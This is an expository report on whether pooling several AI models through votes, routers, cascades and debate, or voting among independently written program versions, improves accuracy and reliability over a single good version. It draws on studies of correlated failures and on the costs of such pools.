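### Votes among recent models

The same pattern appears in plain votes among newer models. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models and had each group vote on 356 multiple-choice questions. In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong, but the vote outscored the best member in only 10 percent of groups.

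That comparison favours the best member, because Kim chose it using the same questions used to score it, while a buyer has to choose a model in advance. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the vote won in 19 percent of groups. The test also left out 144 questions because at least one model's answer couldn't be read. Those questions were harder, and the models disagreed more on them, so a second opinion might have been more useful there.

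Donghwan Kim also explains why a pool of weak models can look diverse. One possible measure of diversity is the share of questions that at least one of two members gets wrong. Across the groups of three, this measure was almost perfectly correlated with the members' average error rate, so anyone who used it to assemble a diverse pool would just be picking weak models. After allowing for accuracy, Kim found that groups whose members failed together more often gained less from voting, but the effect was modest.

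In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran a similar test with 15 models from nine developers, which form 455 groups of three. On average, the vote scored 2 percentage points below the group's best member on an easy mix of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and 10 points below on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. The best model on MMLU-Pro was right 85 percent of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, voting with two partners that were each right just over 70 percent of the time would have improved on that, and at least five other models in the pool were that accurate. Even so, most groups lost accuracy by voting.

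Older models give similar results. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) found that votes among three GPT models averaged 3.7 points below the best of the three, and votes among three Llama models averaged 10.5 points below. Some of the Llama models often failed to give a clear yes or no, which counted as wrong, so the larger loss partly reflects poor instruction-following.

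### A small gain at matched capability

Voting did help in one of Chen's experiments, which used six models whose accuracy on the harder test ranged from 74 to 86.5 percent. The experiment compared a vote among three answers from different models in this group with a vote among three answers from the best single model.

The mixed vote won by 2.7 percentage points on average. Chen repeated the analysis with 60 different ways of dividing up the answers, and the mixed vote won every time, by between 1 and 5 points. This is probably because the different models shared fewer mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

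The result is fragile. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. On the first test, another way of combining the answers also gave a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. Chen describes the benefit as supported in one setting but not established in general. The benefit may also shrink as models improve, because better models make more similar mistakes.

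### The limit set by questions that every model misses

A vote can lose accuracy even when one of its members has the right answer. Other methods might find that answer more often, but many of them face a common limit. Besides routers, these methods include cascades, which start with a cheap model and move on to a stronger one if the first seems unsure. Like a majority vote, both end up giving an answer that one of the models produced. If every model is wrong on a question, all three methods are wrong too. If β is the co-failure rate, their accuracy can't exceed

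1 − β.

The most a router, vote or cascade can gain over the single best model is the share of questions that model gets wrong minus β, the share that every model gets wrong. Suppose a company tests several models on 500 past cases, and its best model fails on 25. If every model fails on 20 of those, combining them in any of these ways could fix at most the other five, a gain of 1 percentage point. The company can calculate this limit before it builds anything. The limit doesn't apply to Mixture-of-Agents, because an aggregator can write an answer that none of the models gave.

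Developers often use the correlation between pairs of models to judge whether a pool is worthwhile. Chen shows that these correlations don't determine the co-failure rate of three or more models. In the two pools below, four types of question are equally common.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First type of question | A and B wrong | Only A wrong |
| Second type | A and C wrong | Only B wrong |
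| Third type | B and C wrong | Only C wrong |
| Fourth type | None wrong | All wrong |
| Accuracy of each model | 50% | 50% |
| Questions that any given pair both get wrong | 25% | 25% |
| Co-failure rate | 0% | 25% |
| Highest possible accuracy for a router | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 25% | 75% |

Measuring the models one at a time or in pairs gives the same results for both pools. But a perfect router could answer every question correctly with Pool 1 and only three quarters of them with Pool 2.

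The last row shows that voting can fail even when the co-failure rate is low. Pool 1 always contains the right answer, but the majority is usually wrong, so the vote does worse than any of its members. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that when errors are correlated, a majority vote can err more often than its average member, but never more than twice as often.

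### How often every model fails

Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, this happened on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. The best model got 83.6 percent right. Picking a model that got each problem right, whenever one did, would have raised that to 94.8 percent.

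Estimates based on pairs of models would have missed more than half of these failures. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 2.1 percent of the problems. The prediction was accurate for two models but became too low as the pool grew. Chen attributes this to problems that every model gets wrong, which a statistical model built only from pairs can't represent.

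Chen fitted a correlation of 0.78. If that value held in Turkmen and colleagues' theoretical model, a pool of unlimited size, made up of systems that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, would still be wrong 7.3 percent of the time.

The co-failure rate depended heavily on whether the models could choose from a list of answers.

| Test | Models | Questions that all models got wrong |
|---|---|---|
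| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| Graduate-level science, no options given | 18 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The last two rows come from the same science test, GPQA-Diamond. When Chen removed the answer options, the models had to produce their own answers, and there began to be questions that every model missed. The pool in the last row is smaller, which by itself makes a shared failure more likely. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to lucky guesses, which hide shared failures on the multiple-choice version.

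These rates are uncertain because they rest on few failures. For MATH-500, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. For the science questions without options, the rate also depends on how strictly the answers are marked. A panel of five language models marked them by majority vote. Accepting an answer if any one of the five approved it would lower the rate to 3.8 percent, and requiring approval from all five would raise it to 24.1 percent.

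Some of the failures on MATH-500 may come from wrong answer keys, or from a marking program that rejects unusually formatted correct answers. The best model's score of 83.6 percent is low for a test that Chen elsewhere describes as saturated. Chen also left out models designed to reason at length before answering, which might have solved some of the problems. In the programming test, by contrast, he kept only problems whose published solution passed the marking program. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company. Other researchers would need to repeat the measurements on a larger sample of failures before anyone could rely on the exact rates.

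### Why a router captures so little of the possible gain

A router has to choose a model for each question before any model answers, so it can choose one that is wrong even when another in the pool would be right. Chen tested four routers on the easy mix of questions with the pool of 15 models. The best single model answered 92.3 percent of the questions correctly and a perfect router would have reached 96.7 percent, so routing could have added at most 4.4 percentage points.

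The most successful router learned from the words and subject of each question. On questions it hadn't seen, the models it chose were right 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for the best single model on those questions. That was about 9 percent of the possible gain, and statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Two more elaborate routers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a short description of every model's strengths, but it chose the best overall model every time and so gained nothing.

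Chen's explanation is that when the leading models disagree, it is hard to predict from the text of a question which one will be right. If two models are good at algebra, a router can't tell from an algebra problem which of them will get it wrong. But the routers were trained on only a few hundred questions, which may have been too few. Chen also didn't test any routers on the mathematics, programming or science sets, where there was more to gain. On the multiple-choice science questions, a perfect router would have beaten the best model by 15 points.

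Routing should be easier when the models have clearly different strengths and the type of task is obvious. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, sending programming and mathematics questions to their respective specialist models beat every mixture. A company can often do this without a trained router, because it already knows which department writes code and which translates contracts.

### Cascades mostly save money

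A cascade has more information than a router, because it has the first model's answer before it chooses whether to call another. Chen combined GPT-5-nano, a cheap model that was right 74.8 percent of the time, with Claude Opus 4.8, which was right 92.1 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and if its answers differed too much, the question went to Opus.

Agreement among the five answers was a good sign of whether they were right. Between a question that GPT-5-nano had answered correctly and one that it hadn't, agreement was higher on the one it got right about 90 percent of the time. On questions held back for testing, the cascade was 11 percentage points more accurate than sending randomly chosen questions to Opus at the same total cost. When Chen added random noise to the confidence signal until it was barely better than a coin flip, the advantage almost disappeared.

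The baseline here is a random split of the work, which would have been less accurate than Opus alone. A cascade like this lets a buyer keep much of a strong model's accuracy while using it less often. With a perfect confidence signal, it could reach a given accuracy with fewer than a fifth of the calls to the strong model that random splitting would need. But it can't help if the cheap model is confidently wrong, or if the strong model fails on the questions the cheap one hands to it.

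### Debate adds little to a vote

In a debate, the models read one another's answers and can revise their own before a final vote. This might help a mixed pool more than voting alone, since one model's answer could lead the others to correct a mistake. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small open-weight models. In the main comparison, 80 teams of three models debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question. The control was a vote over nine answers that the same three models gave independently.

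Debate answered 88.4 percent of questions correctly, and the vote answered 89.4 percent correctly. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was about the same on a second set of questions. Debating teams beat their controls in only 83 of 320 comparisons. Debate also used more computation, because the models had to read each other's answers.

Debate corrected some mistakes, and having different models on a team helped. When most members were wrong in the first round, mixed teams reversed the majority's answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for teams made up of copies of one model. But in most cases, a vote using the same number of answers was at least as effective as debate. One exception was a set of four-model teams with the weakest member included twice, which did 2.8 points better with debate on general-knowledge questions.

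Using more capable models made a larger difference than any of this. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 percent, teams of three middling models 87.0 percent, and teams of three weak models 75.6 percent.

Weak and middling teams still produced some of the largest gains over their own best members. In 19 combinations of team and test, debate beat a single answer from the team's best member by at least 10 points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 points with a plain vote. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that pooling votes from several small models can be substantially better than using the best of them.

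Part of that gain comes from having nine answers instead of one. Elsewhere in the study, a vote over nine answers from a single model raised accuracy by an average of 7 points on general knowledge and 8 on common sense. A fair test would compare the mixed vote with a vote over nine answers from the team's best member. The 19 cases were also selected for their large gains, and they come from models that get many ordinary questions wrong. A buyer who can only run small models on its own computers has more reason to pool them than one who can use a leading model.

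### Tasks with many good answers

All of these experiments except the one on AlpacaEval use questions with one correct answer, so when models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If a company wants names for a product or a researcher wants hypotheses to test, different answers can all be useful. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open-weight models for 50 answers to each of a range of open-ended requests. They counted only answers with different meanings, added up their quality scores, and expressed the total as a percentage of the highest possible score.

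No model was best for every request. On a set of 1,000 requests from real conversations, the best single model scored 23.8 percent, while choosing the best model for each request would have raised the score to 33.0 percent. The best overall model was one of the smallest, with about a billion parameters. It gave many different answers, although their average quality was low. A model that ranks near the bottom on accuracy can therefore be the best choice for producing a first list of ideas for someone else to sort through.

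A trained router reached 26.3 percent, about a quarter of the possible gain. Chen's routers did less well, perhaps because it is easier to predict from a request which model will give a wide range of answers than to predict from a question which model will be right. On the requests held back for testing, splitting the 50 answers between the two best models without a router did no better than taking all 50 from the best one.

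The router helped less on a different set of requests. Liu and colleagues report that it scored at most 40.7 percent there, compared with 38.6 percent for the model that had done best on the original set. But another of the 18 models scored 47.0 percent on the new requests. A buyer who had tried all 18 on a sample of its own requests could have found that model and done better without a router.

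## Are several ordinary versions more reliable than one good version?

Three versions of a program that vote on each output are usually more reliable than one version picked at random. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues report this result from every controlled experiment they knew of. It is much less certain that three ordinary versions are more reliable than one good version. Software engineers argued about this in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2026 researchers took it up again with programs written by AI systems.

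### Why engineers expected cheap reliability

In N-version programming, the teams that write the versions share only a specification, a document that describes what the program must do. The versions all run on every input and vote on the output.

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and one of the method's inventors, suggested in a 1984 paper that developers could get higher reliability at a lower cost by combining versions that had skipped the usual verification testing. Knight and Leveson quote the paper in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

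Using several ordinary versions was attractive because testing a single program has diminishing returns. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one analysis of large IBM systems that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

It also takes many tests to show that a program is reliable. To be 99 percent confident that a program fails on no more than 1 input in 1,000, a developer has to run about 4,600 tests without a failure. For 1 in a million, it takes about 4.6 million tests. But if failures were independent, two versions that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 would both fail on only 1 in a million. In a system where one correct version is enough, such as a reactor shutdown system that either version can trigger, the developer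 could claim the 1-in-a-million rate after each version passed about 4,600 tests.

The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. American regulators expect a critical aircraft system to fail no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

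### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Researchers could test the assumption on less reliable programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known attempt. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

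Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives the first two figures below, which are averages over all the programs and all possible groups of three.

| | Failures per million inputs |
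|---|---|
| Average single program | 698 |
| Average vote among three programs | 37 |
| Average vote among three if failures were independent | 1.5 at most |

A vote among three programs fails when at least two of them fail. The average program's failure probability was 0.000698, so if failures were independent, the vote would fail with probability at most 3 × 0.000698², or about 1.5 in a million. The actual rate was 25 times higher. On average, a group of three was still 19 times more reliable than a single program, but independence would have made it more than 450 times more reliable. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

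Programmers often made similar mistakes in the same difficult geometry. But programs also failed together because of mistakes in seemingly unrelated parts of the code, which at first puzzled Knight and Leveson. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes a mechanism that can produce this pattern. Each launch condition is true if any group of radar points meets some criterion. A program that misjudges one group still gives the right answer if another group meets the criterion, so the mistake shows only on inputs where no other group does, and those inputs are the same for every program.

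Suppose that mistakes can affect the output on a share s of inputs, and that two programs make internal mistakes independently with probabilities a and b. They fail with probabilities sa and sb, and they fail together with probability sab. Multiplying their failure rates would predict s²ab, which is too low by a factor of

1 / s.

If mistakes can show on only a tenth of inputs, the programs fail together ten times as often as you would expect from their individual failure rates. Bishop estimates that this effect could multiply joint failures in the missile program by ten or even a hundred, which would make that program something of a worst case. The choice of problem may therefore explain some of the 25-fold excess.

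### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a careless form of the method. They objected that the programmers were students working alone on a class project, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for versions to differ. In a later experiment at UCLA, paid teams of two worked full-time for 12 weeks from a 64-page specification, under strict rules on communication. Among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

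Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure joint failures, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no published test of whether the programs in the UCLA experiment failed independently. A NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, did include such a test, and it also rejected independence.

They also defended the quality of their programs, which failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment, though that experiment may have used unusually hard inputs. The longer UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, which would make the versions more alike. Experience didn't seem to prevent shared mistakes either. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had faults that coincided with those of a student who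 had none.

The critics were probably right that a stricter process reduces shared faults. Bishop reports that experiments in the late 1980s and early 1990s produced fewer shared faults. In one flight-control experiment, 11 of 12 versions had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance tests. But a better process also leaves fewer faults for a vote to correct. The majority-vote formula, applied to whole programs instead of single answers, gives the chance that at least two of three versions have no faults.

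| Chance that one version has no faults | Chance that at least two of three have none |
|---|---|
| 22% (Knight and Leveson's programs) | 13% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 92% (the flight-control programs) | 98% |
| 99% | 99.97% |

The figures in the second column are pessimistic because a vote can also succeed when two versions have different faults. Bishop estimates that allowing for this would raise the first figure from 13 to as much as 94 percent. Still, he concludes that N-version programming gives the most confidence when the versions are already likely to be correct, so it can't replace careful development in the way Avizienis had hoped it would.

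Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics thought. They concluded that independence did not hold for this one program, and that engineers shouldn't use calculations that assume independence to justify using the method in critical systems. They also pointed out that almost nobody had compared the method with spending the same money on better testing.

### Does voting help more as the versions improve?

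Les Hatton made a similar comparison in 1997, in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*. He accepted that versions don't fail independently, but argued that three ordinary ones would still be more reliable than a single state-of-the-art version that took the same effort. He also expected them to be cheaper in the long run, especially where failures are costly.

The voting advantage is the failure rate of an average version divided by that of an average vote among three. By this argument, three ordinary versions are more reliable than one state-of-the-art version if the voting advantage is larger than the factor by which the state-of-the-art version is more reliable than an ordinary one. Hatton also argued that diversity becomes more cost-effective as the required reliability rises, but that would follow only if the voting advantage grew as the versions improved.

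Littlewood and colleagues checked this with data from two experiments. For the first, they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs, one at a time, to imitate a better development process.

| Worst programs removed | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote among three | Voting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 8 | 83 | 4.7 | 18 |
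| 10 | 58 | 1.0 | 59 |
| 12 | 31 | 1.3 | 25 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

The advantage fell at first and then mostly grew, which supports Hatton. But the largest figures are based on few failures, despite the million tests. Removing 15 programs leaves 12, which form 220 groups of three. These groups averaged 0.18 failures each, or about 40 in total. When two of the 12 programs fail on the same input, the 10 groups containing both fail, so the advantage of 92 depends on only about four inputs.

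The second dataset came from the NASA study of 20 programs, which David Eckhardt's group published in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The programs calculated an aircraft's acceleration from its sensors. Researchers ran each one on about 900,000 inputs, in six settings that differed in how many simulated sensors had failed.

| Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote among three | Voting advantage |
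|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

Here, using several versions improved reliability by a factor of only about 2 to 5 in the four settings where single programs were most reliable, and by far more in the two where they were least reliable. If a company could make one version six times more reliable for the price of writing two more, that version would be more reliable than the group in the first four settings but less reliable in the last two.

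Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. The second changed the conditions the programs ran under without improving the programs. Their preliminary modelling suggested that improving the versions could make failures either more or less dependent on each other, and that developers could hardly know in advance which would happen. The evidence therefore doesn't refute Hatton, but it undermines any claim that several versions are always the better buy.

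A German experiment with reactor software gives one reason the advantage might shrink. Bishop reports that the project found 104 faults in its three versions, 12 of them caused by ambiguities and gaps in the specification. Of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing, 10 came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' individual slips but few of the misunderstandings that several teams could share.

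### What the aircraft makers chose

Airbus and Boeing drew different conclusions from this uncertain evidence. Airbus used diverse software, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. But even Airbus did not rely on diversity for certification. According to Littlewood and colleagues, diversity was an additional reason for confidence.

Airbus also uses its versions differently from Knight and Leveson. In the design that Bishop describes, one computer monitors another that runs different software. If they disagree by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over. A pair needs only two versions, and it is unsafe only if both are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)² if each is free of faults with probability p. On Bishop's pessimistic assumption, a vote among three is unsafe with probability

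(1 − p)²(1 + 2p).

When p is close to 1, that is almost three times as high. The pair does better because it only has to detect a disagreement, while a vote has to produce the right answer. But the pair needs a safe fallback, such as another pair of computers or a reactor shutdown.

By 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues consider it reasonable to think that diversity helped, but nobody can say how much.

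### The experiment repeated with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time using AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They gave the original missile specification to five agent tools, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 produced no complete program. The researchers ran the 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs.

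At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This gap understates how similar most of the programs were, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs and its failures would have coincided with the others' about 85 times by chance. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 30, while the actual number hardly changes.

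Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. It was concentrated in two of the 15 launch conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method uses the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if one angle of the triangle is more than 90 degrees. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent tools.

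Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They describe their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

However, the programs differed more than these averages suggest. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex. The program with 10,469 failures accounts for 56 percent of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, much closer to the 131 for a vote.

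The published counts also imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If so, 5,406 of the 17,296 groups contain at least two of those programs, and these shared failures make the average group fail on 130.96 inputs. Ron and colleagues report an average of 130.99 from all causes, so the inference fits almost exactly. This lets us work out where the improvement came from.

| Source of failures | Average failures, one program | Average failures, vote among three |
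|---|---|---|
| The one very unreliable program | 218 | 0 |
| The 419 inputs that 18 programs got wrong | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting almost eliminated the failures that only one program had, but removed just a sixth of the shared ones. A program picked at random has a 37.5 percent chance of being one of the 18 that share a failure. When three programs vote, there is still a 31 percent chance that at least two of them come from that group.

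A vote seems mainly to protect a buyer who can't tell which version is good and might otherwise pick the program with 10,469 failures. This is an inference from Ron and colleagues' numbers, not a conclusion they state. A buyer who can identify one of the 27 programs that never failed gains nothing by adding two more, and does worse if both contain the shared mistake.

### How a buyer could find the good version

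The 200 acceptance tests were not enough to tell the programs apart. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing all 200. Even the worst program had a 12 percent chance of passing. With 10,000 tests, the shared mistake would show up about 98 percent of the time.

But someone has to know the right answer to each test. Ron and colleagues wrote a reference program and checked it with 82 tests of its own. A buyer with a program like that already has a good version and could just use it.

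Another option is to compare the outputs of several versions during development and have a person investigate each disagreement. Researchers found 31 of 33 faults this way in nuclear reactor software, according to Bishop. On Knight and Leveson's missile programs, the technique found 18 of 27 faults, the same number as more laborious methods. The lower share may be partly due to a stricter rule, which counted a fault only if a correct majority outvoted the faulty version.

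This could also have exposed the circle mistake, because 27 programs did not contain it. A buyer who fixed the mistake could then run a single version. Several versions would be useful for testing even if the vote added little.

The experiment with agents has limits, though. It used one specification and one attempt for each combination of tool, model and language, so another run would give different counts. The specification has been public for decades, and the models' training data may have included discussions of it. Some failures are debatable because the specification is ambiguous about how to compare angles, and some programs compare them differently from the reference program.

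### Twelve models on 224 problems

A second study from 2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covers far more tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed basic tests, formed groups of three and five from the rest, and had each group vote. They counted a program or group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test for that problem.

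Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. To judge how much shared failures had cost, Nogueira and colleagues calculated

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

Voting achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given with three programs, and 44% with five. If failures had been independent, five programs would have reached a reliability of roughly 0.95.

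Using different models helped most. Groups of three programs achieved 0.27 of the possible gain when all three came from the same model, and 0.44 when they came from at least two. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt barely helped. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. Programs from GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and groups from the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Compared with using one randomly picked program, a vote among five would have gained a buyer 3 percentage points, while using GPT-OSS without a vote would have gained 10. Choosing GPT-OSS relies on hindsight, but its lead was so large that a buyer would probably have discovered it by trying the models on a sample of problems.

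Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways and that pairs of weak models failed most alike. This seems to conflict with the multiple-choice evidence that better models make more similar mistakes. It may be because weak models often shared simple errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. Of the 254 programs that timed out on one group of problems, 209 came from four models, and the strongest models never made this mistake. The strongest models may still fail in similar ways on harder tasks, and the study didn't include the largest leading models.

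They also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying flaw of using only a grid's overall dimensions when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Comparing only which tests each program failed would have overstated their diversity.

### What cheap code changes

Cost was once one of the main objections to N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost around N times as much as one, but that language models have made each one much cheaper.

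In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes building five versions of a drawing application, working alone with AI assistance for about 120 evening hours over seven weeks. He estimates that the work would normally take a developer several years. Four versions are nearly complete, and the fifth is more of a sketch. They share a 23,000-line specification and much of their design, so they are far from independent. Hickey compares them to find mistakes rather than having them vote.

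In one comparison, two of the four main versions lost the user's colour when someone dragged the saturation slider to zero and back, so a green shape turned red. The specification didn't cover this case. Each version was consistent with a reasonable reading of it, and a developer with only one version might not have noticed the problem.

Cheap code weakens the old objection to buying three versions of a program, but it also makes one good version cheaper, so it doesn't settle which to choose. A company that can have an AI agent write three ordinary versions for very little can instead have the best available model write one and spend the savings on tests. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, using the best model was the better choice even before any savings were spent on testing.

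Someone still has to write a precise specification, decide which version is right when they disagree, and make each correction in every version. Hickey found that testing the five versions by hand took more of his remaining time than writing either the specification or the code. He found most gaps in the specification as soon as he had a second version to compare with the first, and a third exposed some subtler ones. Later versions mainly confirmed that he had made earlier corrections everywhere, and each still needed its own tests.

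## What does it cost to run several systems side by side?

A company that sends every query to several AI models pays for every answer, and its bill can rise tenfold without any gain in accuracy. If it keeps a second model in reserve, or uses it only for its most important decisions, the extra cost can be as low as a few percent.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, recorded what it cost to put 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions to twelve models. The best one, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, answered 88.3 percent correctly for $5.92. A majority vote among all twelve cost $60.60 and scored 88.0 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The best group of four reached 89.4 percent at 3.1 times the price of Qwen 3.7 Plus. But Nananukul and Kejriwal chose that group using the same questions they scored it on, so a buyer who has to choose in advance should expect a smaller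 gain.

The extra 1.1 percentage points come to about 34 more correct answers for about $12.40, or 37 cents each. That is around 170 times what Qwen 3.7 Plus costs per correct answer. Whether the price is too high depends on how serious a mistake would be. It is too high for sorting routine mail but very low for a decision about a patient's treatment.

*The Universe of Universes*, a paper on pools of language models, makes a similar calculation for each member that a buyer might add. *The Universe of Universes* (2026) divides the gain in accuracy by the increase in cost:

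(accuracy with the new member − accuracy without it) / (cost with the new member − cost without it).

A buyer who knows what a mistake costs can stop adding systems when preventing another mistake would cost more than the mistake itself. Accuracy is often still rising slightly at that point, so the best-value pool is usually smaller than the most accurate one.

The cost also depends on which models are in the pool. Two small medical models from Google, which Nananukul and Kejriwal had to buy through a separate hosting company, made up 46 percent of the total cost, and neither was among the four most accurate. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 86.8 percent for $0.84. Using both it and Qwen 3.7 Plus on every question would have cost only 14 percent more than using Qwen alone.

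### A priced example

Suppose a company wants a summary of the risks in a contract. Developers charge by the token, which is usually a word or part of one, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The contract and instructions come to 10,000 tokens and the summary to 2,000. The company can use Claude Opus 5.5 alone, or it can ask three cheaper models and have one of them combine the three summaries. The table uses list prices from September and October 2026.

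| | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.040 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $0.032 |
| Mistral Large 4 | $1.36 | $4.18 | $0.022 |
| Sonnet 5.5 combines the three summaries | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.052 |
| Mixed pool in total | | | $0.146 |

The three summaries cost $0.094, which is 17 percent more than one summary from Opus 5.5. Combining them is the most expensive step in the pool, because Sonnet 5.5 has to read the contract again along with 6,000 tokens of summaries. In total, the pool costs 82 percent more than Opus 5.5. If the company had asked only whether to sign the contract, an ordinary program could have counted the votes for almost nothing.

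OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol could replace Sonnet 5.5 without changing the total. Its price on 1 December was also $2 and $10, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for programmers. But OpenAI doubles the price of reading when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. Adding three summaries of 3,000 tokens each to a case file of 265,000 tokens would take the request over that limit.

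Having models work together in more elaborate ways can cost even more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, found that splitting the work among several coordinated agents multiplied the average cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. The extra cost comes from coordination, so a company would pay it even if all the agents used the same model.

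### Why list prices can mislead

The example assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, but the numbers differ widely. On the medical questions, Qwen 3.5 9B used 17.6 million tokens and GPT-5.6 Luna used 5.0 million. Some models reason longer than others, and developers split text into tokens in different ways. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routers, found that Qwen 3.5 9B cost 29 percent more per query than GPT-5-nano despite its lower list price, because it split the same text into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer answers.

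A model that uses more tokens can still cost less. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 used 211 million tokens per attempt and cost $105, while GPT-6 Astra used 89 million and cost $235. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $39. A company that already uses Fable 5.2 would pay 37 percent more if it also ran Sonnet 5.5 on every project, and more than three times as much if it added Astra instead. The only reliable way to find out what a second model will cost is to run it on some real tasks.

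Switching between models in the middle of a long task costs extra. An agent rereads much of the same material at every step, and developers give a large discount on text that their model has recently processed. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 Sol as 20 cents to read 100,000 new tokens and 2 cents to reread them. If a model from another supplier takes over halfway, it has to read everything at full price. Losing the discount matters because most of the tokens agents process are reread. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding tasks, rereading accounted for 90 percent of tokens but only 27 percent of the cost when the agent reasoned briefly.

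### Waiting for the slowest model

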